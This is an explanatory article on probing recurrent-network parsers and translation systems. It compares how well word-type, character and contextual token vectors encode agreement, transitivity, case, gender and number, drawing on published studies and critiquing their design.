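# Locating linguistic information in a recurrent network: comparing word-type, character and contextual token vectors

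## The three vectors a recurrent network holds for each word, and how they are tested

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time, carrying forward a summary of the earlier items. In the mid-2010s such networks were the standard tool for machine translation, language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) and parsing (recovering the grammatical structure of a sentence). They represent each word as a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, and training adjusts the network to make these vectors useful for its task. Although the training data for translation and language modelling contain no labels for plural verbs or accusative nouns, researchers can often recover this kind of grammatical information from the vectors, and they have tried to establish where in the network it comes from.

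Suppose a verb's vector indicates that the verb is plural. The network may have learned this for that specific word form, as it could for *were*. If the language has a distinctive plural ending, the network may have derived it from the spelling. Or it may have computed it from the rest of the sentence, for instance from a plural subject. Some networks hold a separate vector for each of these sources, so researchers can test each one and compare the results.

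The comparison depends on the difference between a word type and a word token. A type is a word form considered apart from any sentence, and a token is one occurrence of it. "The children put their toys away yesterday" and "The child put the toys away yesterday" contain two tokens of the type *put*. The verb looks the same in both sentences, although the subject is plural in the first and singular in the second. Köhn (2015) noted in *What's in an Embedding?* that *put* can also be present or past, and that its tense can be identified only from context. A vector that depends on the form alone is identical for every token of *put*.

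### Recurrent networks, LSTMs and BiLSTMs

At step $t$, a simple recurrent network takes the vector $x_t$ of the current word and its own output from the previous step, $h_{t-1}$, and computes a new output $h_t$. Since $h_{t-1}$ already depends on the preceding words, $h_t$ can depend on everything read so far, but in practice it mostly reflects the last few words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate why this is a problem with the sentence "The flights the airline was canceling were full". The verb *were* has to agree with *flights*, five words back, despite the singular noun *airline* between them.

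The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, introduced, copes better with such gaps. It has an additional vector, the cell $c_t$, and gates that control what enters and leaves the cell. A gate is itself a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes afresh at each step from $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$. In the version that Jurafsky and Martin give, the update is

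$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number. The forget gate $f_t$ scales down what the cell already held: a value near 0 erases an entry and a value near 1 keeps it. The vector $g_t$ is new content, computed from the current word and the previous output, and the gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters the cell. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell appears in $h_t$. If some entry of the cell records that *flights* is plural, and the forget gate stays near 1 for that entry, the record survives until *were*.

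An LSTM that reads from left to right has no access to the words still to come, and these often matter. An English verb's object, for example, usually follows it. A bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) therefore consists of two LSTMs with separate weights, one running from the first word to the last and the other from the last to the first. At each position $i$ in a sentence of $n$ words it joins the two outputs end to end:

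$$\text{BiLSTM}(x_{1:n}, i) = [\text{LSTM}_F(x_{1:i});\ \text{LSTM}_R(x_{n:i})]$$

The result depends on the word at position $i$ and on every other word in the sentence. The notation follows *Simple and Accurate Dependency Parsing Using Bidirectional LSTM Feature Representations* (Kiperwasser and Goldberg, 2016), which describes a dependency parser built on these vectors. A dependency parser links each word to the word it depends on grammatically, as a subject or an object depends on its verb.

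### From type vector to token vector

The type vector, written $e(w_i)$ for the $i$-th word $w_i$, comes from a table with one column of numbers for each word form in the vocabulary. Every token of *put* has the same type vector, whatever sentence it appears in. Training adjusts a word's column each time the word occurs, so the vector reflects how the word is used across the training text. For example, the type vector of a verb that nearly always takes an object can encode that fact.

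The columns are independent, so nothing in the table connects *cat* with *cats*. A form missing from the training text, such as *Frenchification*, has no column. Ling, Luís and colleagues (2015), in *Finding Function in Form*, addressed both problems by computing a word's vector from its letters. Each letter has its own small vector, a BiLSTM runs over the letters in both directions, and the two final states together yield a vector for the word, called the character vector. This vector is also the same for every token of a form, so a program can store it once and reuse it, as Ling and colleagues point out. Unlike a type vector, it exists for any string of letters. For the invented word *phding*, the nearest vectors in their trained model belonged to *mixing*, *modelling* and *styling*.

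Spelling conveys more about grammar in some languages than in others. Ballesteros, Dyer and Smith (2015), in *Improved Transition-Based Parsing by Modeling Characters instead of Words with LSTMs*, replaced type vectors with character vectors in a parser that received no part-of-speech tags. The share of words that the parser linked to the right word rose from 78.42% to 84.97% in Basque, which marks grammatical roles with many different endings, but only from 91.64% to 91.98% in English.

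A network can also use both. In the dependency parser examined by de Lhoneux, Stymne and Nivre (2019), in *What Should/Do/Can LSTMs Learn When Parsing Auxiliary Verb Constructions?*, the input vector for a word with letters $ch_1, \ldots, ch_m$ is the type vector followed by the character vector:

$$x_i = [e(w_i);\ \text{BiLSTM}(ch_{1:m})]$$

A second BiLSTM then runs over the words of the sentence and produces the token vector:

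$$v_i = \text{BiLSTM}(x_{1:n}, i)$$

The BiLSTM inside $x_i$ processes only the characters of a single word, while the separate BiLSTM that produces $v_i$ also takes in the neighbouring words. In the two sentences about toys, $e(\textit{put})$ and the character vector are the same, so $x_i$ is too. The token vector $v_i$ can differ because the sentence-level BiLSTM also received the vectors for *children* in one case and *child* in the other. Type vectors and character vectors are both static, meaning that they do not change with the sentence. If a network stacks several sentence-level layers, each taking the outputs of the layer below as its inputs, a word has one token vector per layer.

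Kiperwasser and Goldberg include in $x_i$ a vector for the word's part-of-speech tag, which a separate program supplies. That program can tag the same form as a noun in one sentence and a verb in another, so $x_i$ may already contain some information about the sentence. The parser of de Lhoneux and colleagues uses no tags, so its $x_i$ is strictly static.

### The grammatical properties

Six properties account for most of the experiments.

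| Property | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | The class of the word as used in the sentence | In "Soon she was running the office", *running* is a verb and *office* a noun |
| Number | Singular or plural | *flight*, *flights* |
| Gender | The grammatical class of a noun, and of words that agree with it | Russian *pis'mo* ("letter") is neuter |
| Case | The marking of a noun's role in the sentence | *pis'mo* is accusative in "Masha reads a letter" and nominative in "There's a letter on the table" |
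| Agreement | The person and number that a verb shares with its subject | *chases* is third person singular |
| Transitivity | Whether the verb has an object in this clause | *did* has one in "I did that" |

*What do character-level models learn about morphology?* (Vania, Grivas and Lopez, 2018) gives the two Russian sentences as an example of case syncretism, where one form serves for two or more cases. A static vector can store the gender of *pis'mo*, which never changes, but not its case in a given sentence, because the word is spelled the same as subject and as object.

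Agreement and transitivity need a more exact definition because researchers have to take the labels from annotated sentences. For agreement, de Lhoneux and colleagues combined the person and number marked on the verb into one label, with at most six possible values, from first person singular to third person plural. Their transitivity label records whether the verb has an object in the annotated tree. This label describes the verb's use in a particular clause, and many verbs occur both with and without an object ("she reads a letter", "she reads every evening"), so the word form often indicates only how likely an object is. Agreement is more often visible in the word form, as in the *-s* of *chases*.

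### Probing a frozen network

To test whether a vector carries one of these properties, researchers train a small classifier to predict the property from the vector. This classifier is now usually called a probe, a name that goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers'* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017), which studies networks that evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, uses the other common term, diagnostic classifier. Köhn had already applied the same procedure to type vectors in 2015.

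The researchers take a network already trained on its own task, such as parsing, freeze its weights, and run it over sentences in which the property of interest is labelled. They save the vectors for each relevant word, train a separate probe on each kind of vector, and measure each probe's accuracy on words from sentences held out of its training. De Lhoneux and colleagues, for example, collected vectors for about 14,000 finite verbs from the Catalan training sentences and tested the probes on about 2,000 verbs from other sentences. Their type vectors had 100 numbers, their character vectors 50 and their token vectors 250.

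In the formal set-up of *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a trained network $f$ produces a vector $f_l(x)$ for input $x$ at point $l$, and a probe $g$ maps that vector to a prediction $\hat{z}$ of a property $z$. Comparing the three vectors means holding $f$ and $z$ fixed and varying $l$. The probe's accuracy depends on $g$ and the labelled data as well as on the network.

Most probes are simple. A linear probe gives each label $c$ a score, $w_c \cdot v + b_c$, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector $v$ plus a constant, and predicts the label with the highest score. A probe with one hidden layer first computes intermediate values from the vector and then scores the labels from those, so it can also respond to combinations of numbers. A probe that is too weak may miss information in the vector, but a stronger one may find patterns that the network itself could not use.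 De Lhoneux and colleagues chose a probe with one hidden layer, repeated everything with a linear probe and saw generally the same trends. The probe receives only the vector, so it can use information about neighbouring words only if the vector contains it.

### What an accuracy is worth

A probe's accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how easy the task is. The majority baseline is the accuracy of always predicting the most frequent label. In the data of de Lhoneux and colleagues, this baseline is 81.6% for the agreement of Dutch finite verbs but only 61.6% for Finnish ones. A probe with 85% accuracy would thus be 3.4 points above the baseline in Dutch and 23.4 points above it in Finnish. De Lhoneux and colleagues therefore report the difference from the baseline for each kind of vector, which makes the languages easier to compare.

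The per-word baseline is a stricter standard. It gives each word form the label it most often had in the training data. Because it uses only counts, with no vectors or network, it shows how well labels can be predicted from the word's identity alone. Köhn used the same count as an approximate ceiling for static vectors, because a probe that receives identical vectors for all tokens of *put* must give them all the same label, and on average it can do no better than the label *put* has most often. The ceiling is only approximate because some forms are rare or absent in the training data. A probe on character vectors may label an unseen word correctly from its ending, even though the baseline has no count for that word. Köhn left unseen words out of the calculation, while Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*, gave them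 the most frequent label overall.

The choice of baseline can change what a result appears to show. Belinkov and colleagues probed translation systems that read English, and obtained about 88% on part of speech from the type vectors and about 92% from the first recurrent layer. Earlier studies had compared such figures with the overall majority label and found them impressive. The per-word baseline on this task is 91.95%. The recurrent layer was a clear improvement on the type vectors, then, and still only level with a table of counts. The same systems did better on semantic tags, which separate uses that part-of-speech tags lump together, such as *herself* in "Sarah bought herself a book" and in "Sarah herself bought a book". Here the per-word baseline is 82.00%, the type vectors scored just under it, and the first recurrent layer reached nearly 88%. (These systems read from left to right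 only, but bidirectional versions showed similar trends.)

The contrast comes partly from the tasks. A network that Belinkov and colleagues trained directly to tag words reached 95.55% on part of speech and 91.41% on semantic tags, so context could add less than four points to the count-based baseline in the first task and more than nine in the second. In Czech, the per-word baselines of Vania and colleagues vary similarly between properties, at 92.9% for gender, 88.9% for number and 71.1% for case.

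The baseline also rises with the amount of labelled data. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, computed it for supertags, more than 1,300 fine-grained labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. The baseline was 62.3% with 1% of the labelled sentences, 68.3% with 10% and 71.6% with all of them.

### From accuracies to a location

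Researchers use the order in which the network computes its vectors to infer from these scores where in the network a property arises. The sentence-level BiLSTM receives only the static vectors of all the words. If a property of a word is missing from that word's static vectors but present in its token vector, the BiLSTM must have obtained it from other words, so researchers attribute it to the recurrent layer. If the property is already present in a static vector, the BiLSTM may only have passed it on. De Lhoneux and colleagues state this rule in nearly the same terms for their parser, where they found that information about agreement and transitivity reached the token vectors in different ways.

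Past-tense *put* has the same form with singular and plural subjects, so its static vectors cannot distinguish the two. If its token vector does, that information comes from the sentence. The type vector for *were* may already indicate a plural subject, so a high score on its token vector doesn't show whether the information came from the word itself or the rest of the sentence.

Real scores are seldom this clear-cut, because they average over thousands of verbs of both kinds. Often a probe beats the baseline on static vectors and does even better on token vectors. This is usually taken to mean that some of the information was available from the word and the recurrent layer added the rest. The score can also be lower on the token vector than on a static vector, which de Lhoneux and colleagues take as a sign that the BiLSTM filtered out some of the information. All these interpretations assume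 that a probe's accuracy measures what a vector contains, which later work on memorisation and information theory tested.

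## Agreement and transitivity at three points in a dependency parser

In a study published in *Computational Linguistics* in December 2020, De Lhoneux and colleagues made this comparison in full for agreement and transitivity, using one parser in four languages.

Linguistic theory motivated de Lhoneux and colleagues. In the dependency grammar that Lucien Tesnière published in 1959, the basic unit of a sentence is the nucleus, a content word together with its grammatical markers, whether or not those markers are separate words. *Syntactic Nuclei in Dependency Parsing* (Basirat and Nivre, 2021) gives the examples *chased* and *has chased*, each of which is one nucleus. If a parser represents nuclei, its vectors should contain the same kinds of information about both. Before testing this, de Lhoneux and colleagues had to check that the parser had any information about agreement and transitivity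 in one-word verbs, and how the parser acquired it. They compared the three vectors as part of this check.

### The parser, the languages and the labels

The parser is transition-based, so it builds a sentence's tree in small steps. It keeps a stack of words it is still working on and a buffer of words it has not yet reached. At a typical step it either moves the next word onto the stack or attaches one word to another with a label such as "subject" or "object". A small neural network chooses each step using the token vectors of a few words at the top of the stack and the front of the buffer. After attaching one word to another, the parser drops the vector of the dependent word and keeps only the vector of the word it depends on. The parser therefore relies mainly on a verb's token vector for information about the verb when choosing what to attach to it.

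The sentences came from Universal Dependencies, a collection of treebanks (sentences annotated with their grammatical trees) that covers about a hundred languages under a common scheme. De Lhoneux and colleagues wanted languages of different types, good annotation and at least 4,000 verb groups with an auxiliary, and chose Catalan, Croatian, Dutch and Finnish. Only Finnish is from outside Indo-European, because the threshold ruled out many small treebanks and the large ones come from few language families. The trained parser assigned the right head and label to 87.8% of words in Catalan, 84.1% in Dutch, 81.0% in Croatian and 78.9% in Finnish.

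The main results concern finite main verbs, which have no auxiliary, such as *did* in "I did that". The training sets for transitivity ranged from 6,000 verbs (Croatian) to 14,000 (Catalan), and the test sets from 618 (Dutch) to about 2,000 (Catalan). The transitivity labels describe a clause, while the agreement labels describe a word, since they come from the annotation of the verb form itself.

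De Lhoneux and colleagues used a probe with one hidden layer, following Belinkov, who had found that such probes scored higher than linear ones but showed the same trends. They compared the averages using paired t-tests across the four languages.

### Verbs without an auxiliary

The table gives the accuracy of the probes on finite main verbs, in per cent.

| Task and language | Majority baseline | Type vector | Character vector | Token vector |
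|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity, Catalan | 70.5 | 79.4 | 75.0 | 88.7 |
| Transitivity, Croatian | 55.9 | 71.3 | 70.6 | 79.7 |
| Transitivity, Dutch | 61.7 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 82.1 |
| Transitivity, Finnish | 59.2 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 86.2 |
| **Transitivity, average** | **61.8** | **74.4** | **72.5** | **84.2** |
| Agreement, Catalan | 74.4 | 82.6 | 98.4 | 82.2 |
| Agreement, Croatian | 60.9 | 74.8 | 97.8 | 78.1 |
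| Agreement, Dutch | 81.6 | 85.7 | 96.3 | 87.2 |
| Agreement, Finnish | 61.6 | 63.2 | 93.5 | 86.0 |
| **Agreement, average** | **69.6** | **76.6** | **96.5** | **83.4** |

On transitivity, the type vectors beat the majority baseline by 12.6 points on average, the character vectors by 10.7 and the token vectors by 22.4. All three differences are statistically significant, even with only four languages. The token vectors scored highest in every language, and their lead over the better of the other two ranged only from 8.1 points in Dutch to 11.3 in Finnish. De Lhoneux and colleagues conclude that the BiLSTM obtained the information about transitivity from the sentence.

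The character vectors scored highest on agreement, averaging 96.5% against 83.4% for the token vectors. They did well because these languages mark agreement in the verb's ending. For the Finnish verb *saada* ("to get"), Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* list the present-tense forms *saan*, *saat*, *saa*, *saamme*, *saatte* and *saavat*, one for each combination of person and number. A character-level BiLSTM needs only the last few letters to tell these forms apart.

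De Lhoneux and colleagues describe the contrast as a difference in information flow. Agreement information enters the network with the spelling and passes from the character vector to the token vector, with some loss. Transitivity information appears mostly in the token vector, after the BiLSTM has combined the verb with its neighbours. They interpret the loss of agreement information as filtering, but a lower score can also mean that the information is still present in a form that is harder for a small probe to extract.

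It was not obvious beforehand that a parser would need information about agreement. De Lhoneux and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Mark Johnson in which adding features for subject agreement did not make an older parser more accurate. Johnson's explanation was that the part-of-speech tags already contained this information. The tags in Universal Dependencies do not, and this parser uses no tags anyway, so it could only get agreement information from the words.

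The word "mostly" is too strong for transitivity. Measured as the study does, by distance from the majority baseline, the type vectors alone gain 12.6 of the token vectors' 22.4 points, or 56%. In Croatian the share is 65%. Percentage points are a crude way to divide up information, but they give no reason to credit the BiLSTM with most of it. For these verbs, the figures fit better with the idea that how a verb is usually used gives a good estimate of its transitivity, and the sentence context improves that estimate.

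The Dutch baseline for agreement is high partly because the task is simpler in Dutch. According to the annotation guide, Universal Dependencies' *UD for Dutch*, only pronouns are labelled for person, so a verb's agreement is only singular or plural. By Universal Dependencies' counts, 79% of finite main verbs are singular, which leaves a Dutch probe little room to improve.

The average for token vectors also depends heavily on Finnish. They beat the type vectors on agreement by 6.8 points overall, but by 22.8 points in Finnish, 3.3 in Croatian and 1.5 in Dutch (about nine verbs). In Catalan the type vectors were slightly ahead. Outside Finnish, then, a probe could predict agreement little better from the BiLSTM's output than from the type vectors, even though the BiLSTM also received character vectors that made agreement almost fully predictable.

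In Finnish the type vectors were nearly uninformative about agreement, at 63.2% against a baseline of 61.6%. Part of the reason is probably that each form was too rare in the parser's training data. Every form has its own type vector, so training on *teen* ("I do") doesn't improve the vector for *teemme* ("we do"). In the counts published by Universal Dependencies, the Finnish treebank has 88 forms of *tehdä* ("to do"), and 10,698 verb forms for 27,341 verb occurrences, or about 2.6 occurrences per form. The figure is 3.2 for Croatian, 4.3 for Dutch and 5.6 for Catalan. The Finnish and Dutch counts, at least, include infinitives and participles, and the treebanks have changed somewhat since the study.

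Tests of related parsers support this explanation. In *An Investigation of the Interactions Between Pre-Trained Word Embeddings, Character Models*, Smith, de Lhoneux and colleagues (2018) started from a parser with type vectors only and added other sources of information one at a time. The gains were largest in Finnish, Korean and Russian, whose texts contain many different word forms for their length. This suggested that the parser had struggled to learn good type vectors for these languages. Adding character vectors raised average accuracy over nine languages from 67.7% to 78.3%, and rare words benefited most.

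Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because the same Finnish type vectors were 13.5 points above the baseline on transitivity. If a form is too rare for the parser to learn its agreement, it should also be too rare for the parser to learn whether the verb takes objects. The published figures don't settle what else contributed. Training may not have stored agreement in the type vectors because the character vectors already supplied it, but Croatian character vectors supplied it even more reliably, and Croatian type vectors still beat the baseline on agreement by 13.9 points.

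Finnish is also the only language of the four in which character vectors did better than type vectors on transitivity, by 74.9% to 72.8%. This may be because forms of the same verb share letters. All 88 forms of *tehdä*, for instance, begin with *te-*, so a parser using character vectors can apply what it has learned from some forms to others.

### Punctuation marks and word2vec vectors

A BiLSTM could spread information about a sentence across the token vectors of all its words. If it did so with agreement and transitivity, a high score on the verb's token vector would not show that this information was available to the parser specifically when it processed the verb. De Lhoneux and colleagues therefore trained probes to predict a verb's properties from the token vector of a nearby punctuation mark. For each verb, they used the closest mark attached to it in the tree, looking first to its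 right and then to its left. They excluded verbs without such a mark, which left between 4,000 and 9,000 training examples per language.

On agreement, these probes averaged 70.2%, against a majority baseline of 70.5%. On transitivity, they averaged 66.9% against 61.9%, a small but significant gain that ranged from 1.2 points in Croatian to 7.6 in Dutch. Probes on the verbs' own token vectors had gained 22.4 points. The BiLSTM therefore does not spread this information evenly over the sentence, at least as far as punctuation is concerned. Subjects and objects would be a harder test, since storing information about the verb in their vectors would be more useful for parsing, but the study did not probe them.

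De Lhoneux and colleagues also take the small gain on transitivity as evidence that the BiLSTM computes this property. A comma has the same static vectors everywhere, so any information in its token vector about a particular verb must have come through the BiLSTM. But that information need not include whether the clause has an object. It might only be some trace of which verb is nearby, which would be enough to guess transitivity from how often that verb takes an object.

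The other comparison tested whether any vectors learned from the same text would allow the same predictions as the type vectors, simply because singular and plural verbs, or verbs with and without objects, tend to have different neighbours. De Lhoneux and colleagues trained vectors with word2vec, which learns one vector per word form by predicting each word from those around it. They used the same sentences and vector size as for the parser's type vectors and changed only the training objective.

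The word2vec vectors gave 64.0% on transitivity, which was not significantly different from the baseline, 2.2 points lower. On agreement they exactly matched the majority baseline in all four languages. The parser's own type vectors reached 74.4% and 76.6%. De Lhoneux and colleagues conclude that both properties matter more for parsing than for language modelling.

The results rule out the explanation that the text alone was enough for these scores, but the conclusion about language modelling in general is much less secure. With the study's settings, word2vec ignored every word that occurred fewer than five times, which must exclude a large share of Finnish verb forms, since the average form occurs 2.6 times. The treebanks are also very small for a method normally applied to millions or billions of words.

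An exact tie with the baseline in four languages is suspicious. Dutch *heeft* ("has") is singular and finite *hebben* ("have") is plural, and both are among the most frequent verb forms in the treebank. A probe could memorise such pairs if the vectors distinguished them clearly enough. It did not, which suggests that the word2vec vectors were poorly trained. De Lhoneux and colleagues note that a language model with contextual vectors would be a better match for the token vectors, but they left this to future work because such models are usually trained on very large datasets.

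### Verbs with an auxiliary

In "she has chased the cat", *has* shows that the subject is third person singular, while *chased* would be the same with any subject. Whether there is an object depends mainly on *chased*. Verb groups like this one divide information about agreement and transitivity between words, so they test whether the BiLSTM carries information from one word to another.

They also raise the question of which word represents the group. In Universal Dependencies the auxiliary depends on the main verb, so the main verb's vector represents the whole group once the parser has attached the auxiliary. In the linguist Igor Mel'čuk's scheme, the outermost auxiliary is the head and the main verb comes below it. De Lhoneux and colleagues trained parsers on both kinds of tree and probed the head in each. The scheme had little effect on the vectors of individual words, and the differences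 below come from which word they probed. The figures are percentages averaged over the four languages.

| Task and word | Majority baseline | Type vector | Character vector | Token vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity, main verb | 59.4 | 74.8 | 71.6 | 85.6 |
| Transitivity, auxiliary | 59.4 | 66.2 | 66.3 | 80.6 |
| Agreement, main verb | 71.8 | 72.0 | 72.3 | 71.5 |
| Agreement, auxiliary | 71.8 | 95.9 | 96.7 | 81.9 |

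Transitivity could be predicted from the token vectors of both words. In Catalan, the auxiliary's type and character vectors were no better than the baseline of 66.9%, while its token vector reached 88.5%. Because the auxiliary's form gives little indication of whether the clause has an object, this is stronger evidence that the BiLSTM picks up transitivity from the sentence than any of the results for finite main verbs.

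The results for the other languages are less clear. In Dutch, the static vectors of auxiliaries already gave a gain of about 10 points, possibly because *worden* forms the passive and passive clauses seldom have an object.

A probe for agreement scored 96.7% on the auxiliary's character vector and 81.9% on its token vector, but only 71.5% on the main verb's token vector, slightly below the majority baseline. This result gives no sign that the BiLSTM passed information about person and number to the main verb from the auxiliary or the subject, even though the main verb is often close to the auxiliary and the subject attaches directly to the main verb in Universal Dependencies.

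De Lhoneux and colleagues compared these results with those for finite main verbs. The main verb of a group differed significantly from a finite main verb on agreement (p < 0.01), while the auxiliary did not differ significantly from a finite main verb on either task. They conclude that a parser with only a BiLSTM fails to treat *has chased* like *chased* when the main verb is the head, but succeeds when the auxiliary is the head. They again attribute this to the flow of information. The BiLSTM constructs transitivity information for whichever word is the head, but agreement information is available only at the word whose own form expresses it.

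The parser was no more accurate with the auxiliary as head, averaging 82.7% on those trees and 83.0% on the Universal Dependencies trees. When de Lhoneux and colleagues added a layer that combined the two verbs' vectors, agreement became recoverable from the main verb. Basirat and Nivre later described the study as "some evidence" that such parsers encode nuclei, especially with a layer of this kind.

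The verb groups also suggest that the agreement information in a finite main verb's token vector comes from the verb's own letters, not from its subject. The main verb of a group has a subject too, but a probe recovered nothing about agreement from that verb's token vector. The simplest explanation is that the BiLSTM does not collect person and number from subjects in either case.

The Finnish type vectors scored 89.6% on agreement for auxiliaries, against a baseline of 67.5%, whereas they had been almost useless for finite main verbs. Finnish has few auxiliary forms and uses them constantly. The Universal Dependencies data contain 10,306 finite auxiliaries with a person label, most of them forms of *olla* ("to be") or of the negative verb *ei*. When a form is frequent enough, its type vector can support predictions about agreement. But a probe can memorise a handful of frequent words more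 easily than thousands of rare ones, so the high score doesn't prove that the vectors represent person and number in any general way.

The drop from character vector to token vector recurs here and is one of the study's most consistent results across languages. For auxiliaries it was 10.6 points in Dutch, 14.6 in Finnish, 16.4 in Catalan and 17.4 in Croatian. For finite main verbs it was between 7.5 and 19.7 points.

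### Weaknesses of the design

The study has several weaknesses that de Lhoneux and colleagues do not discuss. These affect the conclusion about transitivity more than the one about agreement. The analysis of them here is based on the published figures.

The BiLSTM receives the type and character vectors joined together, but each static-vector probe received only one of them. The token vectors' 9.8-point lead on transitivity is therefore over the type vector alone. The two static vectors probably contain partly different information, so a probe that received both might do clearly better than 74.4%, which would reduce the gain attributable to the BiLSTM. We can't calculate the size of that reduction from the separate scores, because they don't show whether the two probes failed on the same verbs.

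The study reports only the majority baseline. The stricter per-word baseline would have helped, because it estimates how well a verb's form alone predicts whether the verb has an object. Without it, it is unclear whether the static vectors fell short because the form does not determine the answer or because the parser had not learned well how often each verb takes an object.

The lack of a joint probe on the type and character vectors hardly matters for agreement, because the character vector alone beat the token vector by 13.1 points and adding the type vector could not remove information. It also matters fairly little for the Catalan auxiliaries, because neither static vector improved on the baseline for transitivity. A joint probe could still succeed if transitivity depended on a combination of the two, but that seems unlikely for a small set of frequent words.

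The difference in vector size also favors the token vectors. A linear probe with two labels has 502 parameters when it reads a 250-dimensional token vector, 202 for a 100-dimensional type vector and 102 for a 50-dimensional character vector. With thousands of training verbs, the larger probe has more ways to fit the labels, which may explain some of the token vectors' advantage on transitivity. The effect is probably modest, but the study includes no parser with equal-sized vectors to measure it. Size cannot explain the agreement result, because the smallest vector gave the highest score.

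The definition of transitivity partly determines the result. De Lhoneux and colleagues note that they label the clause rather than the verb, for practical reasons, but they do not discuss how this affects the comparison. A static vector can encode only a verb's tendency to take an object, so some gap between static and token vectors was inevitable for any network that makes reasonable use of context. If the labels had described how each verb is generally used, based on a dictionary for example, the type vectors might have done better than the token vectors. Agreement labels, by contrast, come from the annotation of the verb form, and the form nearly always determines them. The difference in results between the two tasks therefore reflects the source of the labels as well as how the parser works.

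The parser was also trained to attach each object to its verb with the label "object", and the transitivity labels come from those attachments. De Lhoneux and colleagues describe the parser as having no explicit supervision on the probing tasks. That is accurate for agreement, which appears nowhere in the parser's output, but only loosely true of transitivity, because learning to label objects is close to learning token vectors that indicate whether a verb has one.

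The evidence that the main verb of a group lacks agreement information is weaker than the averages suggest. In Croatian, the past tense combines an auxiliary with a participle that itself marks number, as in *rekao* ("said", of one man) and *rekli* (of several people). A probe that could detect this ending would label many plural verb groups correctly. Yet the probes on the main verb's character and token vectors both scored 71.2%, exactly the majority baseline, even though Croatian character vectors gave 97.8% on the endings of finite verbs. Either the parser had not learned to represent whether a participle is singular or plural, or the probes defaulted to the most frequent label and missed information that was in the vectors.

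## Morphology in word vectors and recurrent states of parsers and translation systems

The contrast between agreement and transitivity had a precedent in 2018, when Vania and colleagues probed a different parser for case, gender and number. The recurrent layers added information about case but made gender harder to recover. A probe could predict the gender of Czech words almost perfectly before these layers and much less well after them. Other researchers had meanwhile applied the same method to translation systems, and some of their results seem to contradict the finding about gender. In systems that translated from French, a probe could not predict gender at all before the recurrent layers but had some success after them.

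### Case, gender and number in a parser

Vania and colleagues' parser computes a character vector for each word, joins it to a vector for the word's part-of-speech tag, and passes the result through a two-layer BiLSTM over the sentence. They trained probes with one hidden layer on the BiLSTM's input vector and on its output, the token vector.

They also built a comparison parser, the oracle, which receives each word's correct morphological analysis instead of its letters. For *chases*, the analysis gives the dictionary form *chase* and the labels third person, singular and present tense. The analysis comes from the treebank, so it reflects how the word is used in its sentence.

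The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent. It omits the oracle's input vectors, which scored 100% on all these properties because they contain the answer.

| Property and language | Per-word baseline | Input vector | Token vector | Token vector, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case, Czech | 71.1 | 74.4 | 86.5 | 98.6 |
| Case, Russian | 71.6 | 80.5 | 90.4 | 98.5 |
| Case, German | 35.2 | 35.7 | 80.8 | 99.7 |
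| Case, Finnish | 56.0 | 96.7 | 88.9 | 91.4 |
| Gender, Czech | 92.9 | 98.1 | 71.2 | 58.6 |
| Gender, Russian | 87.7 | 97.4 | 69.9 | 57.3 |
| Gender, German | 56.8 | 63.6 | 75.7 | 78.0 |
| Number, Czech | 88.9 | 94.7 | 84.2 | 84.8 |
| Number, Russian | 83.7 | 94.5 | 85.7 | 83.8 |
| Number, German | 59.1 | 67.1 | 78.3 | 93.9 |
| Number, Finnish | 56.4 | 97.4 | 81.9 | 89.5 |

From the input vector to the token vector, the score for case rises by 12.1 points in Czech and 9.9 in Russian. The score for gender falls by about 27 points in both languages, and the score for number falls by 10.5 points in Czech and 8.8 in Russian.

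Vania and colleagues attribute the rise to case syncretism, as in Russian *pis'mo* ("letter"), which is spelled the same whether it is the subject or the object. In *Syncretism*, Brown and Arkadiev contrast it with the word for "book", which is *kniga* in the nominative and *knigu* in the accusative. A character vector can narrow the case of *pis'mo* to nominative or accusative, but choosing between them requires the rest of the sentence.

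If syncretism is the reason, case should be the hardest property to predict from the input vector, and context should help most in predicting it. Context should help little with gender and number, because the form usually determines them, though there are exceptions such as written Russian *pis'ma*, which can mean "letters" or "of a letter". The Czech and Russian results fit both predictions.

In Finnish, where case endings are mostly distinct, a probe predicted case with 96.7% accuracy from the input vectors but 88.9% from the token vectors. The recurrent layers therefore improve case prediction where the word form leaves the case ambiguous, but not in every language.

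The Finnish results also show that character vectors carry information about words the baseline never saw in training. The per-word baselines are almost identical for case (56.0%), number (56.4%) and all features combined (55.8%), probably because only about 56% of the test words had occurred in the training data and the baseline got nearly all of these right and the others wrong. Probes on the input vectors scored 40 points higher, so they must have predicted case and number correctly for most of the unseen words.

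The German results resemble the Czech ones only for case, though Vania and colleagues describe the two as similar. In German, the scores for gender and number also rise, by 12.1 and 11.2 points, probably because the test words included many articles and adjectives, which take their gender from the noun. A German noun has a fixed gender, so the input vectors' gender score of 63.6% would be surprisingly low if the test words were all nouns. The article *der*, for example, can be masculine nominative or feminine dative. For such words, context can supply gender and number as well as case.

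The input vector is not strictly static because it includes a part-of-speech vector, as in Kiperwasser and Goldberg's parser. The tags come from the treebank and may explain part of the input vectors' lead over the per-word baseline. They don't distinguish a nominative noun from an accusative one, so when the two forms are identical, context is still needed to tell them apart. If anything, the tags raised the input vectors' scores and made the gain in case look smaller.

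### What happens to gender

Gender shows the largest fall in the table. Poor input cannot be the cause, because probes on the oracle's token vectors scored only 58.6% in Czech and 57.3% in Russian, even though its input vectors specify the gender of every word. These scores are lower than those for the parser that reads letters. Case, by contrast, passed through the oracle's recurrent layers almost intact.

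Vania and colleagues conclude that the parser preserves information that helps it predict the tree. Case helps a great deal, because it often indicates whether a noun is a subject, an object or an indirect object. They presume that gender and number help less.

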